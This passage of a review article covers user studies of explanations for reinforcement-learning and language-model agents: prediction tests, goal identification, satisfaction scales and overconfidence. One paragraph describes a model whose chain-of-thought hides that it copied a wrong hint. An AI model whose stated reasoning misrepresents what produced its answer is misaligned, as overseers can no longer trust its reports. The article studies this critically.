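# Testing explanations of language-model agents with user studies from explainable reinforcement learning

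## What do user studies of agent explanations measure?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing a series of actions. Most modern agents run on neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for an action directly from a network's millions of numbers. Researchers therefore build methods to explain an agent's behaviour to the people who debug it, supervise it or work alongside it. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the field that develops these methods for agents trained by reward. In XRL user studies, people read or watch an explanation and then answer questions about the agent. Researchers now run similar studies on language models, which use software tools to carry out tasks and explain their actions in ordinary words.

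### Two kinds of agent and their explanations

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action, and gets back a number (the reward). One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy, π, is the rule that turns a state s into an action, π(s) = a, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) uses a small grid world as its example. Farmers grow crops, skeletons attack everyone, and the agent controls a soldier who can step in four directions or attack. At one point the soldier walks north to protect a farmer and leaves a nearer skeleton alone.

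Someone watching might want to know why. One answer is a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of the scene with the most influence on the action. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way to make it: blur an area of the input image and measure how much the policy's output changes. A reward chart answers in terms of what the agent expects to gain. Its designer splits the reward into meaningful parts before training, such as farmers kept alive and skeletons killed. The total future reward that the agent expects from taking action a in state s, which the field writes Q(s, a), then splits the same way:

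Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), with one term for each type of reward c.

Drawn as bars, the terms might show "north" scoring high on farmers and low on skeletons, and "attack" the reverse.

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. If asked to repair a program that prints the wrong date, it might open the file, run the tests, change one line and run the tests again. Before it acts, the model usually writes a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. In this case it might write that the failing test involves a European date, so the program probably swaps day and month. A user can also ask afterwards why it changed that line, and the model's reply is a post-hoc explanation.

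Either text can be plausible without being faithful. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems, and faithfulness is whether it reflects what actually produced the behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model works out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. If the question includes a wrong hint that the three sides sum to 32, the model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The trace still reads like a calculation. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated the trace as a way to interpret the model.

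This problem predates language-model agents. Some XRL methods learn from human-written explanations to describe an agent's actions in words, and Milani and colleagues warn that the resulting explanations can be plausible without being valid. They reproduce a human's reasons for taking the action, which may have nothing to do with how the policy chose it.

### How researchers build a study

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a study with 124 people, using an agent in a simple strategy game. The study had four conditions, or versions of the material that people saw: saliency maps, reward bars, both together, and a control with neither. The control matters because people can often guess what an agent will do from the situation alone. Only the people who saw both explanations understood the agent significantly better than the control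 group did.

Participants also need a task whose answer the researchers already know. Researchers can run the policy and record what it does, or they can train the agent themselves so they know what it was rewarded for. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, took the second approach and asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. Their survey has most of the other usual parts. Participants first answered two comprehension questions, and anyone who got both wrong left the study. Each explanation method came with a short introduction and another comprehension check. Participants saw the methods and questions in random order, answered with a hidden timer running, and rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

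That survey compared accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing, not with the accuracy of a no-explanation group. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a no-explanation group in any study, though they allow that a bare description of the agent's next action could sometimes replace it. One of the four methods in the Ms. Pac-Man survey was such a description.

An objective measure scores participants' responses against the known answer. A subjective measure records their own ratings of their confidence, understanding, trust or satisfaction. Not every paper uses the terms this way. In *XRL-Bench*, a software benchmark for XRL methods, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) call every test with people subjective, including prediction tests, and keep "objective" for calculations that involve no people. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does separate scores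 from ratings. Its user study counted correct answers and separately collected ratings of qualities such as detail, reliability and trust. For each pair of methods, it set out one hypothesis about the score and another about the ratings, so a method could score higher than another but be rated lower.

### Testing an explanation by simulation

The prediction tests go back to an idea that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out for machine-learning models in general. They complained that researchers judged interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed experiments to replace it. In forward simulation, people get an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output and must work out what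 change to the input would alter it. (A simpler option on their list, forced choice, has people pick the better of two explanations, which measures how good an explanation looks.)

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the counterfactual task, so that researchers edit the input and participants predict what the model will do with it. This version scales better because participants don't have to invent the edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it for explanations that language models write.

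Both kinds of simulation should be judged by how much the explanation improves people's predictions. If people predict 70% of outputs correctly with an explanation and 65% without it, the simulatability gain is 5 percentage points. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats simulation as a test of faithfulness and intelligibility together. A gain is some evidence for both, but a failure is ambiguous, because the explanation may have misrepresented the model or participants may not have understood the explanation.

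Doshi-Velez and Kim also sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task, usually one that lay participants can do. Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy instead of people. The Ms. Pac-Man survey is human-grounded. Towers and colleagues were interested in debugging by developers, but they recruited members of the public through a crowdsourcing site and paid them £5 each. For much of this literature, it is an open question whether results from such a group apply to engineers.

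### Which objective tests suit agents

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer to one input, an agent may take thousands of actions in an episode, so there is more than one thing to predict. Gyevnar and Towers collected the available tests and grouped them by purpose, either debugging an agent or working in a team with one.

| Test | What researchers measure | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
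| Next action | How often people predict the agent's next action or actions | Easy to check; suits any environment | Hard to set up when actions are very many or continuous; sometimes easy to guess; explains little over long tasks |
| Goal | How often people pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Easy to measure; robust to changes in the environment | Needs several reward functions and a trained agent for each |
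| Sub-goal | How often people predict what the agent is trying to do over the next few steps | Explains a lot over long tasks | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual policy | Whether people can find a change to the state that would change the action | Easy to check; suits any environment | Finding the smallest such change takes heavy computation |
| Time taken | How long people need to answer, or a team needs to finish | Easy to measure | Very noisy; in teams, may not track effectiveness |
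| Task completion (teams) | The score that people and agents reach | Generally easy to measure | A team can do well without any explanation |
| Conflict (teams) | How often teammates disagree or get in each other's way | A practical real-world problem | Difficult to measure |

In the grid world, the next-action question is whether the soldier will step north or attack. The choices for the goal question include protecting the farmer, killing skeletons, and dying as soon as possible. A sub-goal might be to cross the nearest bridge. For the counterfactual question, a participant might notice that if the farmer stood three tiles closer, the soldier would have time to attack the nearest skeleton.

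These prediction tests also all limit which explanations researchers can try, because the explanation must not contain the answer. A next-action test can't use "The soldier will go north", though a teammate may want exactly that explanation. Goal tests rule out explanations that state the goal, and typical counterfactual explanations reveal the answers to counterfactual questions. Gyevnar and Towers think sub-goal prediction rules out the fewest explanations. However, researchers may have to label the sub-goals by hand, and then the "known answer" is partly their own interpretation of the agent.

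### What ratings can and cannot show

Ratings are easy to collect, and researchers can use an existing questionnaire. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) published an Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. People use it to rate how much they agree that an explanation is satisfying, seems complete, has enough detail or lets them judge when to trust the system. The same paper includes a set of trust questions distilled from earlier scales. The satisfaction scale is still used, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), which pairs it with a separate questionnaire on trust in automation.

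The evidence behind the scale is fairly thin. Thirty-five people at a research meeting judged whether the items belonged on it, and the items had good internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was 0.86, out of a maximum of 1). But only eight volunteers tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. They gave the good ones about 43 points on average and the bad ones 30, an only marginally significant difference. The bad explanations were also sparse, with irrelevant details and some errors, which made the test much easier than it would have been with fluent, detailed, false explanations.

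Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction as one part of a larger model. In that model, satisfying explanations help users build a correct picture of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They present these links as hypotheses, and their measures of performance include the correctness of users' predictions.

Gyevnar and Towers object to studies that only collect users' ratings of explanations. Researchers often call an explanation successful because participants rated it highly, without testing whether it suits its intended purpose and audience. In their view, ratings measure users' opinions of an explanation, not whether it is useful to them. Ratings may also vary with the wording of a question and with who answers it. Gyevnar and Towers would also measure "actionability", an explanation's ability to affect or change what people do. Taken literally, that definition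 is too broad, since a persuasive falsehood also changes what people do. The prediction tests on their list avoid this problem because they have right answers.

Ratings are decent evidence of whether people will adopt an explanation method. This matters because people ignore explanations they dislike, and an explanation that nobody reads improves nobody's predictions. Gyevnar and Towers grant that ratings show preferences and can shed light on adoption. Hoffman and colleagues call the ease of getting people to adopt a system perhaps the most powerful and direct way to evaluate it, and recall that doctors would not take the diagnoses of early medical programs on faith. But they also observe that many users will settle for shallow explanations, which makes ratings poor evidence of understanding. A study that collects both ratings and a measure of understanding can detect when an explanation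 leaves people sure of a false belief and worse off than if they had never seen it.

### How rare user studies are

Most XRL papers report neither kind of evidence. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed in 2022. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers 238 papers published up to 2024, of which 55 include user studies. Both shares are a little under a quarter, so there is little sign that user studies are becoming more common, although the samples overlap.

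For explainable AI as a whole, the figure looks far worse. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers by keyword and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported a human study. Part of the contrast probably comes from the method, because a keyword search can include papers that propose no explanation and misses human studies that use unexpected terms. Still, 128 is a small number, and the earlier *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) similarly ended up with 97 papers after its own search.

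### Prediction, comparison and trust

Three tests bear most directly on whether an explanation is useful. In prediction tests, people predict what an agent will do next, or what a model would do with an altered input. In agent comparison, people choose the better of two agents when the researchers already know which is better, much as a developer must choose which version to release. Tests of trust calibration measure how closely people's trust matches whether the system is right in each case. Researchers can let participants accept or reject the system's outputs, then count how often they accept a wrong output (overreliance) or reject a right one. Hoffman and colleagues want users to trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others, so an explanation that raises trust for every task fails by their standard.

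## Do explanations help people predict a reinforcement-learning agent's next action?

The evidence is mixed. In two of the experiments below, people who saw a particular kind of explanation predicted an agent's next action clearly better than people who saw none. In a third, explanations seemed to help with some decisions and hurt with others, with no demonstrated benefit overall. The results differ partly because of what the explanations contained and partly because of how the researchers set up the test.

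### One prediction, step by step

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the full account of the strategy-game study with saliency maps and reward bars. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map. The four quadrants around it contain forts, towns, cities and sometimes another tank, some friendly and some enemy. The agent has to attack something every turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

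Participants first saw only the map and the score. They clicked on the object they expected the tank to attack and typed a reason. The screen then showed the agent's choice, along with the explanation for their group (the control group got none). On the first map, the agent attacked an enemy fort and earned 21 points for the damage plus 100 for destroying it. People in the reward-bar group could then see the gain or loss the agent had predicted for each option. Participants scored one point for a correct prediction and zero for a wrong one. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Each person made 14 predictions, with 12 minutes for the first and 8 for each of the others.

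People see the explanation after they make their prediction, so it can't give away the answer. It only helps if they learn something from it that they can use on the next map.

Other researchers order the steps differently. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people saw all the explanations before predicting new behaviour. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which 29 people predicted a move without an explanation and then with one. The second design lets researchers compare each person's two predictions, although people might also improve just from thinking about the move twice. A third option is to leave the explanation on screen during the prediction, which mostly tests whether people can read the explanation.

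### Good descriptions, uneven predictions

After the last map, participants in Anderson and colleagues' study described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded the answers. This is called mental-model scoring, where a mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. The rubric gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximize its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. The researchers added a few points for subtler insights and deducted a few for misconceptions. Two researchers independently labelled a fifth of the answers and agreed 90.2% of the time, then one of them labelled the rest.

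On these scores, only the group with both explanations beat the control group (p = 0.005). That group also saw more saliency maps than the saliency-only group, up to four rows instead of one, so it's hard to tell how much of its advantage came from combining the two methods. Reward bars helped a few participants notice a bug in the agent. During training it had sometimes attacked its friends at random, so it still predicted heavy penalties for hurting them, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars.

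At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted the agent's next action correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. At three others, the control group did best and the people with both explanations did worst. At two more, no group beat random guessing, and at one of these nobody in the reward-bar group was right. Accuracy didn't improve as people worked through the maps.

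Anderson and colleagues don't report a test of overall accuracy. They argue that combining results from such different situations would cancel out real effects, and they concede that it remains unclear whether reward bars helped people predict. The argument is reasonable, but judging each decision separately leaves more room for chance results. With about 31 people per group and 14 decisions, every group is likely to do best on a few of them by luck.

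The rubric may explain why people who described the agent better didn't predict it better. It gives credit for the ideas that the designers wanted the agent to follow, but the agent's actual choices didn't always follow them. On the sixth map, one control participant predicted correctly, reasoning that the target had the lowest health of any enemy. A participant with both explanations reasoned that the agent attacks enemies with more health, which the rubric counts as correct, and got the prediction wrong.

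Information overload is another possible cause. Anderson and colleagues calculated in their 2019 paper that seeing both explanations added more time to every decision than the sum of what each added alone. People who saw both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. One of them complained that it was confusing to work out the main factor from all the maps and bars.

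### Explanations built from causes and goals

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, found a clearer benefit. Their agent played a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They hand-drew a graph linking each action to the quantities it affects, and those quantities to the agent's goals of destroying enemy units and buildings. Software learned the size of each effect while the agent trained.

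Suppose a viewer asks why the agent built supply depots and not barracks. The agent has one supply depot, and the software compares this with a situation where it has three and barracks would have been the better choice. The software then explains that more supply depots are more desirable right now because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This explanation gives the action's immediate effect and the final goal but leaves out any steps in between.

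The study split 120 participants evenly into four groups. One group saw only the gameplay with a description of the scene. A second also got "relevant variable" explanations, which say that an action is likely to increase some quantity. A third got causal explanations in the short form above, and the fourth got them in a more detailed form. Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about the agent's actions. They then watched eight new clips and picked the agent's next action from a short list. In four of these clips, the agent followed a causal chain that participants had already seen. In the other four, participants had to combine chains from different examples.

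A correct answer scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1, and a wrong answer scored 0, for a maximum of 16. The averages were:

| Explanation | Prediction score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Short causal | 10.90 |

People given short causal explanations scored significantly higher than people given no explanation (p = 0.006) or relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). People given detailed causal explanations didn't score significantly higher than either group. This scoring is a little generous, since a person who always answers "I don't know" gets 8 points. But Madumal and colleagues also rescored the answers with no credit for "I don't know", and the result held. People with no explanation then got about 4.2 of the eight clips right and people with short causal explanations got about 5.5, a simulatability gain of roughly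 15 percentage points. People with short causal explanations still missed about a third of the clips, and they did slightly worse on the new combinations than on the familiar chains.

The satisfaction ratings partly matched the prediction scores. On five-point scales, people rated the short causal explanations 0.7 to 1 point higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. When the short causal explanations were compared with no explanation, only the ratings for sufficient detail differed significantly. Participants rated their understanding before the prediction task, and those ratings didn't differ significantly in either comparison, even though the people with short causal explanations then predicted the agent better.

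Trust didn't differ significantly either. Madumal and colleagues had expected people who understood the agent better to trust it more. They suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent first or, more simply, that the agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. If it isn't, understanding it better shouldn't make people trust it more, so the lack of an increase doesn't count against the explanations.

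### Naming the danger

Alabdulkarim, Mansi and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that a trained agent keeps an estimate of how good each action is but not of why. A robot that received penalties near a staircase ends up with low values for the squares around it, and nothing in those values refers to stairs. The researchers therefore train extra neural networks alongside the agent, which they call influence predictors. Each one receives rewards from a single source c, such as a type of dangerous object, and learns the strength of that source's influence on each action:

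U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

r_c is the reward from source c on this step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because of the absolute value, U_c measures how strongly a source matters, whether it is good or bad.

To explain a choice, the software simulates the agent's path and the path the user expected. If the expected path is more influenced by danger on average, the explanation mentions the danger. If not, the software checks whether the expected path is less influenced by the goal, then whether it is more costly, and finally whether it earns less reward. In one explanation from the study, going down would take the agent through regions influenced by "the dangerous blue obstacles", while "going up feels safer".

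In the experiment, 81 people watched an agent on a small grid and predicted whether it would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes on the grid were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. In the first round, the software assigned the danger so that every prediction was wrong, and participants then saw an explanation. The same shapes stayed dangerous for the next two rounds, and only those two counted towards the results. Besides the experiential explanations, the study included a heatmap of the agent's values, a comparison of the average values of the two paths, and a control group that saw only the correct answer.

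| Explanation | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90.48% | 95.24% | 85.71% |
| Heatmap | 78.95% | 78.95% | 63.16% |
| Average values | 80.95% | 80.95% | 66.67% |
| None | 75.00% | 70.00% | 55.00% |

The improvement over no explanation was significant, but the improvements over the heatmap and the average values were not. The groups were small. The last column corresponds to 18 of 21 people who saw experiential explanations and 11 of 20 who saw no explanation. Participants gave the experiential explanations the highest average rating on everything except trust.

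Alabdulkarim and colleagues also looked at the reasons participants wrote for their predictions. Of the people who got experiential explanations, 71% reasoned from the kind of information in them (objects and rewards). The figure was 21% for heatmaps and 28% for average values. Those two groups mostly relied on what they had already seen the agent do, much like the people with no explanation.

This is good evidence that people used the explanations, but the task suited the explanations very well. Participants mainly needed to know which shapes were dangerous, and the explanation could simply name the colour. It's unclear how much the method would help when an agent weighs many things at once. The researchers also applied it to Crafter, a more complicated survival game, but there they checked only whether the influence predictors matched the agent's own values and didn't ask people to predict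 anything.

### Why some explanations carry over to the next decision

The explanations that worked best in these studies gave people information they could reuse in new situations. "Blue is dangerous" applies to every map with blue shapes, while average values of 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down accurately describe the agent's preference but apply to only one choice on one map. Likewise, relevant-variable explanations, which link an action to a quantity without giving the action's purpose, were barely better than no explanation. People who also learned the goal could work out what the agent would do in a clip they hadn't seen.

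Reward bars worked similarly on maps with enemy tanks. The tank-controlling agent earned rewards for damaging enemy forts but had no reward type for enemy tanks, so it ignored a tank whenever there was another enemy to attack. Most people expected it to defend a friendly city from an enemy tank, and 77% predicted wrongly on the worst of these maps. Of the 19 people who got that map right, 68% had seen reward bars, compared with about half of all participants. This difference is only suggestive, but the groups with reward bars also did best on the other two maps with enemy tanks, and their comments show the right reasoning. One participant wrote that destroying an enemy base gives more points than destroying a tank.

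The bars could also mislead people. Many who had seen them made their predictions by imagining what the next set of bars would look like. Anderson and colleagues found that the reward-bar group referred to the current map significantly less often than the other groups did, and general knowledge of an agent's rewards doesn't help much if people overlook the current situation.

Knowing how to fix one of an agent's mistakes doesn't seem to teach people how to fix others. *ACTER* (2024) tested a method for explaining an agent's failures. Participants studied examples of crashes. One group learned which earlier action the agent should have changed and what it should have done instead, while the other learned only which action to change. Both groups then tried to work out how to prevent ten new crashes, this time without explanations. The group that had seen the better actions succeeded 42.59%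 of the time, and the other group 42.22%. The study tested diagnosis rather than prediction of the agent's next action, and it had no group that received no explanations.

### When contrastive explanations help

Madumal's "why not" explanations and the experiential ones are both contrastive, meaning they explain what happened by comparing it with something else. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested one form of contrastive explanation and found no advantage, even though people often explain things to each other this way.

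The researchers gave participants a decision tree, a flowchart of true-or-false questions about the agent's position in a maze. In a complete explanation, every branch ended in an action such as "up" or "stay put". In a contrastive explanation, some branches ended in "same as Alice". Alice was an imaginary player whose rule participants had memorized: go up in one half of the maze, down in the other, and stay put if something is in the way. The contrastive explanation can be shorter if the agent often acts like Alice. The researchers tested every combination of small trees (4 or 5 endpoints) and large trees (9 or 10), and left the tree on screen while participants predicted the agent's move.

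Accuracy ranged from about 72% to 92%, with no significant differences, so the researchers concentrated on speed. Participants answered significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller one, and they found complete trees significantly easier when those trees were small. Contrastive trees never did significantly better on any measure, even when they were about half the size of the complete trees. 98% of participants correctly answered a memory question about Alice's rule, so forgetting it doesn't explain this result. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping a second policy in mind may take extra effort.

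This result is consistent with the success of "why not" explanations, because the comparison serves a different purpose in each case. Alice's rule uses it to shorten a description. The rule gives no reason for the agent's action, and people have to recall half the answer from memory. In StarCraft, the comparison with another action identifies the reason for the agent's choice. Contrastive explanations probably help people when the contrast supplies a reason and burden them when it only shortens the description.

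The maze study's findings also apply more narrowly than its title suggests. The agent was a set of randomly generated rules, not a trained network, and the trees matched those rules in over 99% of the states tested. Real policies rarely fit into a tree with ten endpoints, and a tree that approximates one will sometimes be wrong. The researchers also excluded 36 of the 87 people they recruited for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable with flowcharts.

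### What a next-action score leaves out

A decision tree on screen contains the agent's action for every state, so a high score shows that people can follow the tree and not that they have learned anything about the agent. A sentence that names the next action is the extreme case. Anderson, Madumal and Alabdulkarim all got around this by having people predict a decision other than the one explained. It's a sensible solution, but it changes the question to whether an explanation teaches people about future decisions. An explanation could be an excellent account of one unusual action and still fail this test. (Explanations in free text are harder to handle, and later sections return to them.)

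Many actions are also easy to guess. In the grid experiment, people with no explanation were right at least 70% of the time. In the tank game, nearly everyone correctly predicted the attack on the fifth map, because it had only one enemy. Easy decisions make every explanation look equally good. Researchers can avoid this by reporting easy and surprising decisions separately, each with a control group. If they tested only surprising decisions, the score would no longer reflect how well people predict the agent in ordinary use.

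People's preferences may also depend on how obvious an action is. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) reports that 82 participants preferred explanations of an agent's overall strategy to explanations of a single action. The example was simple enough that the best action was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

The hardest limitation to overcome is that one action reveals little about a long plan. A person could learn to predict most of a tank's attacks without noticing that it becomes reckless when about to die, a pattern that 15 of Anderson's participants described in writing. Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking people to predict several actions in a row, or the action that the agent considers worst. Even with these tests, a developer can't review an explanation for every action in a long episode.

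## Do explanations of reinforcement-learning agents raise confidence more than accuracy?

People are often confident and wrong about an agent after seeing an explanation of it, but it's unclear whether the explanation causes their overconfidence. The study that shows this overconfidence most clearly had no group without explanations. In the experiment that comes closest to a proper test, explanations raised both accuracy and confidence.

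### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

The Ms. Pac-Man survey by Towers and colleagues used goal identification to test whether people understood an agent's long-term behaviour, not just its next move. The researchers trained four agents in the same way and changed only the reward:

- Eat dots: the agent gets 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: it gets 1 point for each energy pill, and 1 for each ghost it eats while a pill has turned the ghosts blue.
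- Survive: it gets half a point for every time step it stays alive.
- Lose a life: it loses half a point for every time step it stays alive, so it does best by dying quickly.

Few people would play for the last goal, but Towers and colleagues included it because developers also need to recognize behaviour that seems irrational to them.

Each question showed a moment from the game and an explanation of one agent's behaviour. The same 20 moments appeared with explanations for all four agents, so participants couldn't infer the agent's goal from the game screen alone. Every participant answered four questions for each explanation method, which gave 400 answers per method.

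The first method found a similar moment in the agent's training and played a video of what the agent did next. With these videos, people identified the right goal 53.0% of the time. The second, a reward forecast, described and charted the agent's predicted rewards over the next 40 time steps. Accuracy was 34.9% with the forecasts, 28.7% with a sentence stating the agent's next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map. Random guessing would give 25%.

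Only people who saw the videos did clearly better than guessing for all four goals. With reward forecasts, accuracy was 50.5% for the agent that was trying to die, because it was the only one with negative forecasts, and averaged about 30% for the other three goals. With next-action sentences, accuracy was 46.5% for the "survive" agent, but people who saw these sentences chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, so part of that score reflects a preference for the answer. Even with the videos, only 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right.

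### Confidence and accuracy in the same survey

The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each level of participants' confidence, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar moment | 80.0% (5) | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Reward forecast | 56.2% (16) | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
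| Next action | 55.6% (9) | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 21.4% (14) | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and about 38% of those answers were right. With the next-action sentences, they were very confident in 48 answers and got 10 of them right, while guessing would have got about 12 right. Accuracy with this method hardly changed across the middle three confidence levels, and few answers were at the two extremes. Towers and colleagues conclude that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but it's safer to conclude that confidence did not predict whether an answer was right.

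People who saw the videos did tend to be more accurate when they were more confident. Excluding the five "very unconfident" answers, their accuracy rose with each level of confidence, from 31.2% to 60.3%. They therefore had some reason to rely more on the answers they felt sure of, though about two in five of their "very confident" answers were wrong.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a much smaller study, also found that people could adjust their confidence sensibly after watching an agent. Participants tried to work out what triggered the agent's behaviour. Six of the eight who could request particular clips changed their confidence in a way the researchers considered justified, as did four of the five who could not choose their clips. An earlier version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), also describes confirmation bias needlessly raising confidence in an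 answer that was only partly right. The study had only 13 participants and no group without videos, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the Ms. Pac-Man result.

The word "confident" also has no exact meaning. Someone choosing between four goals might feel confident with a 50% chance of being right, so the survey can't show exactly how overconfident people were. But this vagueness doesn't explain why "confident" answers were no more accurate than "neutral" ones for two of the methods.

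After using each method, participants rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal. They rated the next-action sentences 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the videos at 3.56, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the sentences. The reward forecasts had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest rating, 3.01. A sentence about the next move is much easier to read than a chart of 40 expected rewards, and participants may have thought they understood the agent when they had only understood the sentence.

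### How people misread saliency maps

For every goal, the most popular answer among people who saw saliency maps was wrong. They tended to think that the dot-eating agent's goal was energy pills and ghosts, that the ghost-eating agent's goal was survival, and that the surviving agent's goal was pills and ghosts. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were "eat dots", and no other answer got more than 25.

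Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if the network relies on the same features for a goal as people would. If the map highlights some dots, a person will probably assume that the agent is trying to eat them, but the map only marks what influenced the action. It doesn't show whether the agent is moving towards the dots, avoiding them or using them in some less obvious way.

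This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for a systematic error is weaker than it looks. If everyone had guessed at random, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that the right answer came first for none of the four goals (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The lopsided answers for the agent that was trying to die are better evidence, since 37 is well above the 25 expected from guessing.

Saliency maps worked better in an earlier experiment that asked a simpler question. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested an agent that had learned to rely on hint pixels in the image while playing Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Without saliency maps, 67.7% of viewers thought the agent mainly used the ball, while with the maps, 67.7% identified the hint pixels. The maps directly showed which parts of the image the agent used, whereas people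 in the Ms. Pac-Man survey also had to work out why an agent used them.

### What it would take to show a rise in confidence

The survey by Towers and colleagues can't show that the explanations caused people to overestimate their ability to predict goals, as they write, because they didn't ask people who saw no explanation how confident they were. Those people would have averaged about 25% accuracy, since every game screen appeared equally often with each goal. But they might have been as confident after seeing only the game screen as the people who also saw explanations.

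The next-action sentences are the closest thing to a baseline, because they contained so little information about the goal. Participants were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers with these sentences, 68% with the videos, 47% with the saliency maps and 45% with the reward forecasts. Only the videos raised confidence above the baseline, and they also raised accuracy by 24 points.

A proper test needs a comparison without explanations, and it needs accuracy and confidence for the same answers in both conditions. To find out which of them rises *more*, researchers also need to measure them in the same units. They could ask people for the probability that each answer is right and calculate:

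overconfidence = average stated probability − share of answers that are right

The studies in this section that measured confidence all used scales such as "not confident" to "very confident", so they can show whether confidence rose but not whether it rose more than accuracy. That comparison would be possible if participants had estimated their chance of being right as a percentage. For example, if people without explanations were 50% sure on average and got 40% right, while people with explanations were 70% sure and got 45% right, overconfidence would have risen from 10 to 25 percentage points even though accuracy improved.

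Most XRL studies lack either a control group without explanations or a measure of confidence in each prediction. The next-action studies by Anderson and colleagues, Madumal and colleagues, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues all had control groups, but confidence in each prediction wasn't among their main measures. Towers and colleagues interpret two earlier studies, which used agents trained with different rewards, as showing high confidence and poor performance. One of them, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), showed every group some kind of video summary, so it had no group without explanations.

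Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, found that explanations made people much more accurate, but they didn't ask how confident people were in each answer. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee from a fictional recipe and had to work out what had changed in its surroundings, such as an essential object being in the wrong place. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. The explanation group also saw generated images of what the agent would have expected to see in order to choose the right action. The 37 people in this group were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the 33 people in the control group.

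The explanation group also reported more satisfaction and trust. The extra trust was appropriate if people meant the error reports, which had become more useful, but it would be strange if they meant the robot, which failed in all four scenarios.

### An experiment in which both rose

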